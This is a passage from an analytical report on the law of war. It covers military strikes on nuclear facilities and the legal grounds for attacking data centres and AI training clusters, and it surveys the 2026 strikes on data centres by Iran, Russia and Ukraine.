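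The attack on Al-Kibar drew less attention than its importance would suggest. Israel destroyed the Syrian reactor on 6 September 2007 and then refused to comment for almost a month. US officials said Syria had not yet loaded the reactor with fuel. Syria said the target was a military building and quickly put up new buildings on the site. At first, only Iran, Russia and North Korea condemned the attack. Mohamed ElBaradei, who then led the IAEA, criticised the United States for holding back its intelligence and Israel for bypassing verification, and was "horrified" by how little protest followed. Mayhew credits the attack with prompting the IAEA's 2009 decision on attacks against nuclear facilities.

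Governments could have written a stricter rule in 2005, when they adopted two agreements that make it a crime to sabotage a nuclear facility. Both agreements exempt the activities of armed forces during armed conflict, despite objections from some delegations. Several governments seem to have wanted to stop terrorists from attacking nuclear sites while keeping the option themselves.

### Iran's enrichment plants, Bushehr and Barakah

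Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined about a week later. In *Attacks on Nuclear Facilities*, Mukhatzhanova (2026) cites an IAEA report of extensive damage at the Natanz and Fordow enrichment plants and at the Isfahan conversion facilities, where Iran changed uranium from one chemical form to another. During the attacks, IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi told the agency's board that the conflict risked collapsing the non-proliferation regime (IAEA, 2025).

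At the General Conference that September, Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, called the strikes an assault on the credibility of safeguards and cited resolution 487 as a precedent. The British think tank BASIC notes that the speech closely resembled the one his predecessor gave about Bushehr in 1985. Iran had also drafted a resolution to ban such attacks, but it postponed the vote until the 2026 session after US pressure, according to Ynetnews' *Iran pulls resolution banning strikes on nuclear sites after US push*.

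It is unclear what happened to Iran's draft. After the 2026 session ended on 18 September, Russia's mission in Vienna said that delegates had failed to agree on any of the conference's five customary resolutions, according to the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti (2026). Those resolutions cover the agency's regular work, including safeguards and nuclear safety. Russia was not a neutral observer, and its mission's statement did not mention Iran's draft.

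By then Iran had been through a second war. World Nuclear News reported that in early March 2026, days after the war began, Grossi had no indication that the fighting had damaged any Iranian nuclear site. Later that month, strikes again hit Natanz and the heavy-water plant at Arak, and projectiles began landing around Bushehr.

Bushehr is Iran's only working nuclear power station. Its single reactor, a 915-megawatt Russian model, entered operation in 2013 (American Nuclear Society, *IAEA provides updates on Iran nuclear facilities*). On the evening of 17 March, a projectile destroyed a structure 350 metres from the reactor. The IAEA confirmed this the next day and found no damage to the reactor and no injuries, but did not identify the projectile (World Nuclear News, *'Projectile' hit 350 metres from Bushehr nuclear reactor*). Iran told the agency that another projectile hit the premises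 on 24 March, again without damaging the plant (Arab News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges ‘maximum restraint’*, 2026).

On 4 April a projectile landed close to the site. A fragment killed one of the plant's security staff, and the blast affected a building, according to UN Geneva (2026). It was the fourth such incident in recent weeks, according to UN News (2026). Radiation levels did not rise. Grossi warned that even the outlying buildings of a nuclear plant may contain vital safety equipment.

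On 17 May, a drone hit an electrical generator outside the inner security perimeter of the Barakah nuclear power station in the United Arab Emirates, starting a fire and cutting off external power to one of the reactors. Operators ran emergency diesel generators for about 24 hours (Arms Control Association, *Drone Strike on UAE Nuclear Plant Raises Concerns*, 2026). A reactor that loses all power can overheat and melt down, so an attacker can cause a disaster without hitting the reactor itself. Emirati officials said the attack came from Iraq, which suggests an Iranian-backed militia, but nobody has independently confirmed who was responsible.

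The Security Council condemned the Barakah strike "in the strongest terms" on 26 May, but had issued no such condemnation after the bombing of Natanz and Fordow in 2025. The danger of contamination may explain part of the difference, but the United States can also veto any condemnation of itself or Israel. Mukhatzhanova notes that the United States has also become less willing to criticise Russia on this subject. It abstained on an IAEA resolution about Ukraine's nuclear facilities in September 2025, and voted against another about attacks on Ukraine's energy network in March 2026.

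### Did Iran's safeguards breaches cost it protection?

On 12 June 2025, the day before Israel attacked, the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. The finding concerned uranium traces at undeclared sites, which Iran had failed to explain during years of investigation, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. The board did not find that Iran was diverting material from Natanz or Fordow to weapons. In November 2025, Grossi still maintained that the agency could not give an assurance that Iran's programme was exclusively peaceful, a much weaker claim than that Iran was building a bomb.

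On 9 September 2026 the board voted by 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. By then the dispute also covered Iran's refusal to let inspectors back into the bombed sites or to account for its enriched uranium. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) describes Council action as unlikely because Russia and China, which opposed the referral, have vetoes.

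Neither vote gave anyone a legal right to bomb Iran. When a country breaks its safeguards agreement, the board can report it to the Security Council, which can then impose sanctions, as it did on Iran after the 2006 referral, or authorise force. A breach also does not make an enrichment plant a military objective. An attacker would still need evidence that Iran was using the plant, or intended to use it, to make weapons material. Unexplained traces at other sites might be a small part of that evidence. The September 2026 referral cannot justify the earlier strikes, since it came after them and much of the dispute by then was about access to the sites they had damaged.

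The breaches did weaken Iran's political protection. Mukhatzhanova finds that Iran's record affected many governments' responses to the bombing, as the debates at the 2025 General Conference showed. Iran could cite resolution 487, but unlike Iraq in 1981, it could not say that the inspectors were satisfied. This gave governments that might have condemned an attack on a country in good standing a reason to say less.

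### The dispute over preventive strikes

The attackers' case starts from the fact that inspectors cannot stop a country from using its uranium. Iran enriched uranium to 60 per cent, which takes most of the work needed to reach weapons grade, while the IAEA was inspecting its plants. A government could therefore build up a stock under inspection, then expel the inspectors and enrich it to weapons grade before anyone had time to respond.

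A government could also build a second plant where inspectors do not know to look, as Iraq did. After the 1991 war, inspectors uncovered a large secret enrichment programme there, even though Iraq's declared sites had passed inspection. The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Model Additional Protocol, an agreement that countries can sign to give inspectors more ways of finding hidden sites. Syria still built most of a reactor at al-Kibar without the agency's knowledge.

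An attacker who reasons this way sees an enrichment plant as a threat whatever its owner says, and waiting for proof of a weapons programme may mean waiting too long. The UN Charter does not clearly allow a state to act on that reasoning, because it permits self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". The International Court of Justice has held that self-defence requires an armed attack, although in two other cases it avoided ruling on imminent threats. A UN panel accepted in 2004 that a state could use force against an imminent threat, but "imminent" is a stretch for a plant that might someday produce bomb material if its owner chose to.

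*Armed Attack on (Military) Nuclear Programs* (Karimi, 2026) examines five cases and concludes that states have not changed the law by carrying out these attacks. States used to reject such attacks consistently and now disagree about them, but the ban on force is a peremptory norm, a rule so basic that only the international community as a whole can modify it. Nearly a third of states have taken part in or supported at least one of the five operations, which is well short of the whole community. Even that figure overstates support for such attacks, because it includes the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and the invasion of Iraq in 2003, neither of which was mainly a strike on nuclear facilities. Karimi teaches law in Iran, but the conclusion does not depend on accepting Iran's account of its own programme.

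Critics of preventive strikes argue that attacks end the inspections that would reveal a weapons programme. Before the strikes of June 2025, the IAEA could estimate Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent to within a fraction of a kilogram. The stock was enough for ten weapons if enriched further. The strikes badly damaged Iran's enrichment plants, but they also left the agency less certain about this material. It believes that more than 200 kilograms remain at one site but cannot say how much of the rest survived.

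Iranian Deputy Foreign Minister Kazem Gharibabadi accused the attackers of bombing safeguarded sites, disrupting inspection and then using the disruption as a pretext for a resolution against Iran (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In *Statement by H.E Reza Najafi before the Board of Governors*, Najafi (2025) argued that the IAEA itself decided to withdraw its inspectors after the attacks. In a June 2026 paper, Iran (2026) added that the IAEA has no established procedure for inspecting a bombed facility, so Iran and the agency would first have to agree on one.

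This is partly right, since inspectors cannot safely enter a collapsed enrichment hall during a war. But Iran also chose to suspend cooperation and has refused to send the agency updated reports on its nuclear material, which it could do without letting anyone into a damaged building. In September 2026 its president said that Iran was willing to accept verification as part of a wider diplomatic agreement. Iran seems to be withholding access partly to gain leverage in negotiations.

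Critics also argue that bombing inspected sites teaches governments to hide them. Hendrix predicts in Diplomatic Courier that governments will conceal facilities, restrict inspectors and rely more on nuclear deterrence. Iraq's history fits this prediction, because it developed its secret enrichment programme in the decade after Israel destroyed its inspected reactor. It is hard to know how much the attack contributed, since Iraq was also fighting a long war with Iran and had other reasons for wanting nuclear weapons.

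Al-Kibar fits the prediction less well. Syria had hidden the reactor from the start, so Israel's bombing did not end any inspections, and Syria made no visible attempt to rebuild. The case for preventive strikes is therefore stronger for secret sites than for inspected ones, but most of the facilities that states have bombed were inspected.

### Safeguards or fear of radiation?

Most of the sites in the table were inspected, which suggests that safeguards don't protect facilities from attack. The table can't settle the matter alone, because it leaves out the hundreds of inspected facilities that nobody has bombed, but most of those are in countries that no one was thinking of attacking. In the cases where a government did want to destroy a site, the presence of inspectors did not stop it. The uninspected weapons plants of India and Pakistan have survived, but both countries have nuclear weapons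 to deter an attack, as well as their pact.

Safeguards might still increase the political backlash against an attacker. Israel met near-universal condemnation for bombing Iraq's inspected reactor in 1981, but near-silence for bombing Syria's secret one in 2007. But Iraq bombed Bushehr in the 1980s, and the United States bombed Tuwaitha in 1991, with little political backlash even though both sites were under safeguards. The attacker's identity, whether there is already a war and how strongly the victim protests seem to matter at least as much. Iraq pressed its case against Israel for years, whereas Syria barely admitted that it had lost a reactor.

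Fear of releasing radiation explains more than safeguards do about which facilities were spared. No state has deliberately destroyed a fuelled power reactor. Israel hit both Osirak and al-Kibar before they contained fuel, and its prime minister said this was the reason for the timing of the Osirak strike. In 2026 the attackers hit Natanz again, while strikes near Bushehr left its reactor undamaged. Israel and the United States bombed enrichment and conversion plants hardest, and Mukhatzhanova points out that these do not carry the same risk of a radioactive release as reactors.

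Even so, this fear has not kept fighting away from power stations. Russia seized Zaporizhzhia while it was operating, and Mayhew reports that drones damaged the containment structure of one of its reactors in April 2024. The drone at Barakah hit equipment that helped keep a reactor safe. The fear also did not stop the coalition from destroying research reactors at Tuwaitha that the US military itself described as operating. Perhaps the coalition judged the danger acceptable because research reactors are small.

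Bushehr's survival also does not prove that fear of radiation deters attacks. Iran's enemies worried far more about its enrichment plants than about a power reactor under inspection, and Russia, which had built the reactor, would have objected to its destruction. Iran's enemies may have left it standing because they had little to gain from hitting it. A better test would be a large, fuelled reactor making plutonium for an enemy's bombs, but no state has yet bombed one.

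Israel attacked Natanz even though IAEA inspectors had been visiting the site for more than two decades. The attack shows that safeguards offer little protection to a site that is valuable to an attacker and fairly safe to bomb. A frontier training cluster would be similar in both respects.

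## When does the law of war allow an attack on a data centre?

No treaty gives data centres the special protection that Article 56 of Additional Protocol I gives nuclear power stations, so an attacker has to apply the Protocol's general test for military objectives, in Article 52(2). The same test is part of customary law, so it also binds states outside the Protocol, such as the United States, Israel and Iran.

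The law of war prohibits attacks on a data centre that serves only civilians, but one that an army relies on for operations can become a lawful target. Lawyers disagree mainly about sites that an army might use later, and about how much weight to give the civilian customers of a shared building.

### Nature, location, use and purpose

To meet the first half of the test, an object must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, use or purpose.

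The "nature" criterion covers things that are inherently military, such as tanks and air-defence systems, which an enemy may attack even when they are idle. It does not cover a commercial data centre, but the Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* (2026), an article by two law professors at West Point, makes an exception for structures that form an integral part of military infrastructure. The "location" criterion covers sites that have military importance because of where they are. Moffet and Travers, in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, give the example of a data centre inside a secure military area, where an army might want computing power nearby.

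Whether the law allows an attack on a data centre usually depends on the centre's use or purpose. An army is using a data centre, in the legal sense, if it processes intelligence there, plans operations on its computers or runs military AI on them. Purpose means intended future use, so an attacker may strike before the army starts using the centre.

The law sets no fixed probability of future military use that makes a civilian object a lawful target. The Lieber Institute's *Ukraine’s Attacks on Oil Infrastructure and the “War-Sustaining” Debate* (2026) cites the Tallinn Manual, an expert restatement of the law on cyber operations, which requires that a reasonable attacker could conclude from reliable information that the enemy is going to convert the object to military use. A US Navy handbook applies this idea to civilian runways, which may become lawful targets once the enemy's military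 air bases are out of action. By the same reasoning, the more of an army's own data centres an attacker destroys, the easier it becomes to argue that the army will move to commercial ones.

The Lieber Institute's article on dual-purpose objects argues that a data centre may qualify as a military objective before any military use. It says that a contract for military use can be sufficient evidence of the enemy's intent, and that servers with the right capabilities could also qualify. It mentions computers with exceptionally high processing power, which describes a frontier training cluster. Its example is El Capitan, a supercomputer at a US weapons laboratory that supports nuclear simulations. El Capitan already does military work, so it does not show that processing power alone is enough. The article also warns against presuming that such infrastructure is a lawful target.

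Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* takes the narrower view that the particular building must itself serve the military or be almost certain to do so. A contract between a cloud company and an army is not enough by itself. This seems the better reading. A contract that names a building is good evidence about that building, but a general contract with the company is weak evidence about any one site. A cluster's capability is not enough either, because the test depends on what the enemy intends to do with it. If capability were enough, every large cluster in a country at war would be a target.

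### Contribution, advantage and backup copies

The threshold for an effective contribution is fairly low, since the contribution must be real but need not be direct. Just Security's analysis of the Amazon strikes contrasts a data centre that stores military intelligence with one that holds only personnel records for park rangers employed by the US Army Corps of Engineers. The second contributes nothing to military action, even though the Corps belongs to the army.

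The second half of the test is a definite military advantage, which the Pentagon's Law of War Manual defines as one that is concrete and perceptible. According to Just Security's guide to civilian infrastructure, political, economic and psychological gains do not count, and neither does the hope that enough damage will push the enemy to negotiate. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Definition of military objectives* adds that the law prohibits attacks offering only a potential advantage.

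Backup copies complicate this. Cloud companies keep the same data in several places so that the loss of one site does not interrupt the service, and commentators give three different accounts of what that does to the advantage:

- The Lieber Institute's article on dual-purpose objects argues that destroying one of several copies might not give the attacker the advantage that the test requires. The site would then not be a military objective at all.
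- UNIDIR argues that an attacker must assess the advantage without regard to backups.
- Just Security argues that destroying one copy still offers a definite advantage, but a small one, which would justify less civilian harm.

UNIDIR's position is hard to reconcile with the treaty's words "in the circumstances ruling at the time", since a working backup is one of those circumstances. The other two positions differ less than they seem to. If a complete copy takes over within seconds, an attacker gains almost nothing by destroying one site, unless the plan is to destroy every copy. In that case each strike brings some advantage, and lawyers generally accept that a commander may assess advantage in the context of a wider operation.

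A backup can preserve an army's files, but it does not replace destroyed AI chips. The redundancy argument is therefore weakest for a large training cluster, unless the army can get equivalent capacity elsewhere.

### When the attacker is not sure

An attacker often won't know what is running inside a data centre, and must then apply the presumption of civilian use in Article 52(3). The Lieber Institute's *The July 2023 Revision of the DoD Law of War Manual* explains that earlier editions of the US manual denied that customary law contained any presumption of civilian status. Since July 2023, the manual has required commanders to presume that an object is protected unless the available information indicates that it is a military objective.

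The presumption does not require the attacker to be certain. Just Security describes a sliding scale on which the attacker weighs the target's value and the chance of success against the remaining doubt and the civilian harm a mistake would cause. But the attacker must make that judgement before striking. Iranian state television said that Iran had hit Amazon's Gulf data centres "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting enemy forces, which is not a lawful reason for an attack.

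Data centre operators keep quiet about what they host, mostly for security, which makes doubt about whether a site is civilian more common. Hickey and colleagues advise companies to say publicly that their sites are civilian and what harm an attack would do, because an attacker must consider the information it has.

### Four invented sites

A data centre that serves only banks and shops is a civilian object, however important it is to the economy. The case is harder when a bank serves the armed forces. CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare* reports that a strike on 11 March 2026 hit a data centre linked to Bank Sepah in Tehran, which held salary data for Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Paying soldiers helps to keep an army together, but a late salary affects the fighting only indirectly. An attacker relying on the payroll alone would struggle to show a definite military advantage.

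In the second data centre, an army runs a system that selects targets, next to the servers of civilian customers. The site is a military objective because of this use, even if the army rents only a small part of it. The rules on proportionality and precautions may still prohibit an attack. If the army moves its system elsewhere and nobody has good reason to expect it to return, the site becomes a civilian object again.

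The third site, a frontier training cluster where a company is training a model for civilian customers, is also a civilian object. The finished model might be very useful to an army, but that is only a possibility without reliable evidence that the army intends to use it. A state that destroyed the cluster for fear of what the model could do, as it might under MAIM, would probably be attacking a civilian object.

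The company may plan to sell the same model to everyone, including the army, and nobody seems to have settled how the test applies then. The closest comparison is with the Wildberries warehouses, whose status depended on whether they regularly supplied the military. The Lieber Institute's *Wildberries and the Unit of Analysis in Targeting Law* (2026) stresses that Ukraine never alleged that the Russian state was procuring equipment through the warehouses. A developer with a standing contract to deliver each new model to an army would look more like a military supplier. An attacker would have a stronger case still if the army had ordered that particular model and was waiting for it.

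At the fourth site, a developer is training a model specifically for an army. This cluster is a military objective by use, much like an arms factory, because "military action" includes supplying the forces as well as fighting. The advantage from destroying it need not be immediate, but it must be more than speculative, which is harder to show if the model is years from completion and the war is likely to end in weeks.

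Now suppose the fourth site finishes the job, the army copies the model to its own computers, and the cluster goes back to civilian work. The cluster is no longer a military objective, even if the army uses the model every day. Just Security's analysis of the Amazon strikes says that having trained a military model before its deployment is not enough to make a data centre a military objective. A finished model is a set of files, and destroying the building where a developer made it does not delete the army's copies. US forces reportedly used Claude, a model from the American company Anthropic, during the 2026 war on Iran, but that alone would not make the clusters that trained Claude lawful targets.

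The answer changes if the cluster still runs the model for the army or keeps retraining it on new military data, because both are present uses. Evidence that the army plans to retrain the model on that cluster could satisfy the purpose criterion.

### When an army shares the building

Under the majority view, a building used partly for military purposes is a military objective as a whole. Michael Schmitt, who wrote Just Security's guide to civilian infrastructure, belongs to a minority who think the civilian part stays protected if the attacker can identify and hit only the military part. Both sides agree that separate structures need separate assessments. If a campus has six data halls in six buildings and an army uses one hall, only that building becomes a military objective.

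Lawyers disagree more sharply about how the proportionality rule applies to a shared building. The United States and Israel hold that, when an attacker cannot hit one part of a building without damaging the rest, the whole building is a military objective and the damage to its civilian parts does not count. The ICRC holds that an attacker must still weigh the harm to those parts and to the building's civilian functions. The attacker must also look for feasible ways to reduce that harm, such as a cyber operation that disables only the military servers.

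The American and Israeli position follows the wording of the rule, which counts damage to "civilian objects", since the building is no longer one. But it has an odd result in a data centre. If an army rented a single rack, an attacker would not have to count damage to thousands of servers belonging to other customers. The ICRC's position fits the purpose of the rule better and has wide support. At an expert meeting convened by the ICRC, most participants agreed that an attacker must consider the civilian use of such an object, and many found the point uncontroversial. Even a 2013 US joint targeting manual says that civilian needs must be "carefully balanced against the military benefits", which is hard to reconcile with the position commonly attributed to the United States.

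An international court considered the problem after the Old Bridge in Mostar was destroyed during the Bosnian war. In 2013, the trial judges found that the bridge was a military objective because one side's troops relied on it, but that destroying it was disproportionate, partly because this cut residents off from food and medical supplies. In 2017, the appeal judges did not enter a conviction for the bridge because it was a military objective, and they did not discuss whether the attack was disproportionate. The case gives the ICRC's view some support but does not settle the dispute.

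Both views require an attacker to count expected deaths and injuries in and around the building, damage to neighbouring civilian buildings, and foreseeable physical harm from lost services, such as patients who die because a hospital's systems fail. They differ over whether the civilian servers themselves count. It is also unsettled whether the loss of a service counts when nobody is physically hurt, and whether data is an "object" that an attacker can damage. Just Security gives the example of people in Dubai who could not reach their bank accounts. Inconvenience alone does not count, but severe hunger caused by the lost access would. An attack that injures few people could therefore pass the proportionality test even if it causes enormous economic disruption, especially under the American and Israeli view.

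Moffet and Travers take a stricter view, arguing that bombing a shared data centre may be indiscriminate even when an army is using it, because a bomb cannot hit only the military servers. This seems to go too far if the building is a single military objective, because the attacker is then aiming at a lawful target. Their point about precision is stronger as an argument about precautions, because bombing the building is difficult to defend where a cyber operation would achieve the same result.

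In *The Dangerous Rise of "Dual-Use" Objects in War*, Hathaway, Khan and Revkin argue that the label "dual-use" casts suspicion on places that civilians depend on and makes armed forces less reluctant to hit them. They examined US air strikes in Iraq and Syria from 2014 to 2018 and found that the targets included water infrastructure, schools and medical facilities. Most large data centres could be labelled dual-use, since almost any of them could do some military work.

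### Economic targets and the single-site rule

A data centre can also help a war effort by making money. The United States interprets "military action" to include an enemy's "war-sustaining" capability, so it treats some economic objects as lawful targets. The usual example is oil for export, which pays for weapons. Most states and commentators reject this interpretation because almost any productive business sustains a war to some extent.

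The United States does not claim that every source of revenue is a target, according to the Lieber Institute's article on Ukraine's oil strikes. A former Pentagon general counsel acknowledged that each extra link between an object and its military contribution generally makes the advantage from attacking it less certain. The article, by a US Army lawyer, argues that an attacker can sometimes "follow the money" from an export terminal to the front. The more an enemy depends on one source of revenue, the easier this is to prove. Ukraine's security service says that oil extraction and refining provide about 90 per cent of Russia's defence budget.

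The critics have the better argument, because money can be spent on anything and the treaty requires a contribution to military action. Even on the American view, an attack on commercial AI would be difficult to justify, because it is hard to name a country that depends on data centres to fund its army as heavily as Russia depends on oil. An attack on a data centre that processes payments for oil exports would be easier to justify. The United States also has reason to be careful with this doctrine, since 45 per cent of the world's data centres are on its territory, according to Moffet and Travers.

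An attacker has to judge each site separately, whatever it believes about revenue. The Lieber Institute's Wildberries article applies this rule to whole companies. By mid-August 2026, Ukraine had struck more than twenty of the retailer's warehouses and described the campaign as "long-range sanctions". Unlike sanctions, the law of war applies to individual objects rather than companies, so shared ownership does not turn two hundred warehouses into one target. An attacker may treat what it has found at some sites as evidence about another, but it needs more evidence as the network gets larger.

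Likewise, Amazon's cloud contract with the Pentagon does not make targets of all its data centres, of which there are over 900 in more than 50 countries. Cloud computing does make the rule harder to apply, because an operator can move a military workload from one building to another, and intelligence from last month may be out of date. If an army ran a single system across several sites, an attacker might argue that they should be assessed together, as lawyers sometimes do with the linked parts of an air-defence network. That argument would cover only the sites running the system.

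### The duty to keep military and civilian uses apart

Each side in a war must also take all feasible precautions to protect civilians and civilian objects under its control from the effects of attacks. For data centres, this chiefly means keeping military work away from civilian customers. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) argues that putting military data and models in a shared commercial cloud makes civilian infrastructure a more plausible target and makes the harm harder to contain. SMEX, a digital rights group, believes that data centres should never be lawful targets, but it implicitly accepts that they can become lawful targets, since it calls on governments and operators to take precautions to prevent this.

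Just Security's analysis of the Amazon strikes describes three ways to comply. A state can keep its armed forces out of civilian data centres, as South Korea did by building a dedicated one for defence. It can rent from a private company but keep the military equipment separate, for example in the self-contained modular data centres that Amazon supplies to the Pentagon. If neither is feasible, it can at least avoid sharing data centres with hospitals and banks.

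The extent of the duty is uncertain because it requires only what is feasible, taking military needs into account. Moffet and Travers want physical separation everywhere and compare a shared data centre to a munitions factory in a residential area. UNIDIR leaves open whether the law requires this. Israel argues that large technology companies give it computing capabilities that state-owned data centres cannot match. Hickey and colleagues add that cloud companies often separate military and civilian data only in software, on the same machines, and that many cannot yet separate them physically. Software separation may prevent customers from reading each other's files, but it does not protect them from a drone strike on the building.

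Much of civilian protection has to happen before a war starts. The ICRC's *Before the fighting begins* (2026) argues that states should plan military objectives with civilian protection in mind, and *Data Centers at War* (Klonowska and Schmitt, 2026) makes a similar point about where states put data centres and how they protect them. Even if a defender ignores this duty, the attacker must still respect proportionality and take precautions.

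Military and civilian uses of AI are easier to separate for inference than for training. A company can run an army's copy of a model in a dedicated building without moving its other customers, but it cannot split a training run this way if the run will produce one model for both the army and the public.

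## Which data centres were attacked in 2026, and on what grounds?

Iran, Russia and Ukraine attacked commercial data centres in 2026, and a missile, apparently American or Israeli, hit a state bank's data centre in Tehran. CEOBS's *The environmental risks from attacks on data centres* (2026) cites a conservative estimate of 27 attacks by 17 October and says more followed. Iran and Russia said their targets served enemy forces, while Ukraine called its strikes retaliation. Nothing in their public statements suggests that any of the three chose targets based on whether a site trained AI models.

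### The Gulf and Tehran, March and April

Before dawn on 1 March, the day after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Iranian Shahed drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Both belonged to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, says debris from a nearby strike damaged a third AWS site, in Bahrain. Just Security was less sure, writing that the drone might have narrowly missed the data centre or been meant for another target.

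The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water from the fire-suppression systems caused further damage. ICT4Peace records that banking, payment, food-delivery, transport and logistics services failed across the two countries. Most customers recovered by restoring backups or moving to other regions. But in September AWS told customers that it could not recover data stored only at two of the sites, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*.

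UNIDIR describes the 2026 strikes as the first documented military strikes to deliberately target commercial data centres. Government data centres had been attacked before. CEOBS cites a Microsoft report that Ukrainian government data centres were among Russia's first cruise-missile targets in 2022.

On 11 March a missile struck the Bank Sepah data centre in Tehran, which held salary data for the Revolutionary Guard. A Georgia Tech article by a doctoral researcher tentatively attributes the missile to US or Israeli forces and gives no official reason for the strike. The same day, according to The Intercept, Iran's semi-official Tasnim News Agency listed dozens of sites in the region as "Enemy Technology Infrastructure", including Microsoft and Google data centres.

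On 31 March, Iranian state media extended the threat to a long list of American companies, including Apple, Intel and Nvidia. The next day, an Iranian drone reportedly hit an Amazon data centre in Bahrain. On 2 April, Iranian state media claimed an attack on an Oracle data centre in Dubai, but Georgia Tech reports this only as a claim.

### Did the Amazon sites serve the US military?

The Revolutionary Guard linked the Amazon sites to the enemy's military and intelligence activities, but accounts of its statement differ on why Iran attacked them. In RUSI's version, Iran wanted to *identify* what role the sites played, which amounts to admitting that it did not know what they were used for. In The Intercept's version, it wanted to *highlight* that role, which asserts a military use without giving evidence of one.

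Amazon hosts Maven, the US military's AI-enabled targeting system, and has had long-term contracts with the Israeli military, according to RUSI. But nobody has publicly shown that any of this military work ran in the buildings Iran hit. Just Security pointed out in March that the United States requires cloud companies to keep government and military data on American soil or on Defense Department bases. Moving such data to Amazon's Gulf sites would have needed special authorisation, and Just Security knew of none.

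That is decent evidence against American military use, but it is not conclusive, because such an authorisation might well be secret. The American rule also does not cover Israeli or Emirati military data. One lawyer told The Intercept that even cloud providers may not be able to tell which services a particular data centre supports. ICT4Peace concludes that the public record does not establish any military workload at the struck sites, and people outside Amazon probably cannot determine more than that.

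The law judges attackers on the information available to them at the time, so the legality of the strikes depends more on what Iran knew than on what was actually on the servers. RUSI considers it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether the US or Israeli military used these sites. It suggests other motives, such as scaring investors away from the Gulf, hurting the American technology companies that drive the US stock market, and disrupting daily life. Georgia Tech notes that Iranian weapons also hit airports and hotels, so the data centres may simply have been large, fragile targets without their own air defences.

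### Russia's strikes on Kyiv, September

RUSI predicted in March that others would follow Iran's example. By 17 September Russia had hit a data centre in Kyiv that, according to the Russian state outlet RT, ran servers for the Ukrainian armed forces. Russia carried out at least five more rounds of strikes in the next two weeks, and each time its defence ministry said the sites served a specific military function.

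Most of the functions that Russia's defence ministry attributed to the sites were in communications. On 23 September drones struck sites in Kyiv belonging to NewTelco and United DS. The ministry called NewTelco a key exchange point for the Ukrainian defence ministry's internet traffic and said that United DS handled data and international links for the intelligence services, according to Mulko (2026), writing for the Russian state outlet Vesti. On 27 September the Russian ministry said it had hit data centres run by Omega Telecom and Kyivstar because they gave Ukrainian forces high-speed internet (Xinhua's *Russian Defense Ministry says strikes hit data centers serving Ukrainian military* (2026)). On 30 September it described De Novo, whose data centre was also hit, as one of the main points for exchanging internet traffic on the Ukrainian army's behalf (Sputnik's *Russia Hits De Novo Data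 Processing Center Working for Ukrainian Military* (2026)).

The ministry made a more serious claim about DataGroup, which Russia struck around 25 September. It said the site processed and transmitted intelligence for Ukraine's forces, according to Sputnik's *Russia Hits DataGroup Data Center in Kiev Providing Ukraine Intel* (2026).

The strikes of 29 September hit the Bi-mobile and Parkovyi data centres (Xinhua's *Russia strikes 2 Kiev data centers, missile depot in overnight attack* (2026)). The ministry said that one carried information including military intelligence. In a statement carried by Sputnik's Chinese service, it said the other served state and commercial users, including services that the army needed. By Russia's own account, the second site was therefore dual-use.

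The attack of 23 September cut off fixed-line internet for about 100,000 households in and around Kyiv, according to Ukrainian officials cited in *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia* (Antoniuk, 2026). Antoniuk also reports damage to at least six Ukrainian data centres and to equipment belonging to the telecoms companies Kyivstar and Ukrtelecom.

Russia's justifications do cite a relevant kind of reason, since a building that processes battlefield intelligence contributes to military action. The claims are also plausible in general, because, as RUSI notes, Ukraine runs its Delta battlefield management system on the public cloud. But this does not show that Delta was running in any of the Kyiv buildings, and a ministry's description of a target it has just bombed is weak evidence of what was inside. Even if every description is accurate, Russia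 would still have had to weigh the harm to civilians who relied on the same equipment.

### Ukraine's strikes on Yandex and Sberbank, October

Ukraine responded by attacking Yandex, Russia's largest technology company, which runs a search engine, taxi, food delivery and payment services, and a cloud business with about 64,000 customers. On the night of 7 October, drones set fire to its data centre at Sasovo, south-east of Moscow. The site stopped operating completely and no one was injured, according to Meduza's *Ukraine strikes Yandex data center housing two of the company's supercomputers* (2026). Antoniuk's *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike* (2026) reports that connectivity on Yandex's network fell to around 70 per cent of normal.

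On 9 October drones disabled part of a second site, in the Kaluga region. Over the following weekend they shut down a third, in Vladimir. People had trouble opening email, ordering taxis and food, and paying through Yandex Pay. Alice, Yandex's voice assistant, stopped working in some homes. The failures also affected businesses that rented Yandex's servers, including retailers, internet providers, an online psychotherapy service and the Russian segment of TikTok.

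After the first strike, Yandex said it had moved workloads to its other data centres. By the third, it was advising customers to consider recovery plans that did not depend on switching between its sites. It also changed its terms of service to exclude liability for failures caused by drone strikes.

The following week Ukraine hit a data centre that Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, was still building. By 23 October it had also targeted a server farm owned by the social network VKontakte. Euronews' *Ukraine hits Russian data centres in blow to Moscow's AI capabilities* (2026) reported persistent failures in payments, navigation and cloud services, and quoted experts who expected repairs to take months or years.

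President Zelensky said Ukraine struck the Yandex data centres because Russia had attacked, and was still attacking, Ukrainian ones. "We always respond in kind," he told reporters. Benson (2026), in *Ukraine's Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained*, describes the strikes as part of a wider campaign against infrastructure that large Russian businesses depend on, and notes that the campaign had not previously targeted data centres.

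### Is retaliation a legal ground?

Retaliation does not make a civilian data centre a lawful target. Article 52 of Additional Protocol I, which binds both Russia and Ukraine, forbids both attacks and reprisals against civilian objects. Ukraine would have to show that each site was a military objective, and it could not do that by pointing to what Russia had done in Kyiv. On the majority view of the law, economic damage would not be enough either.

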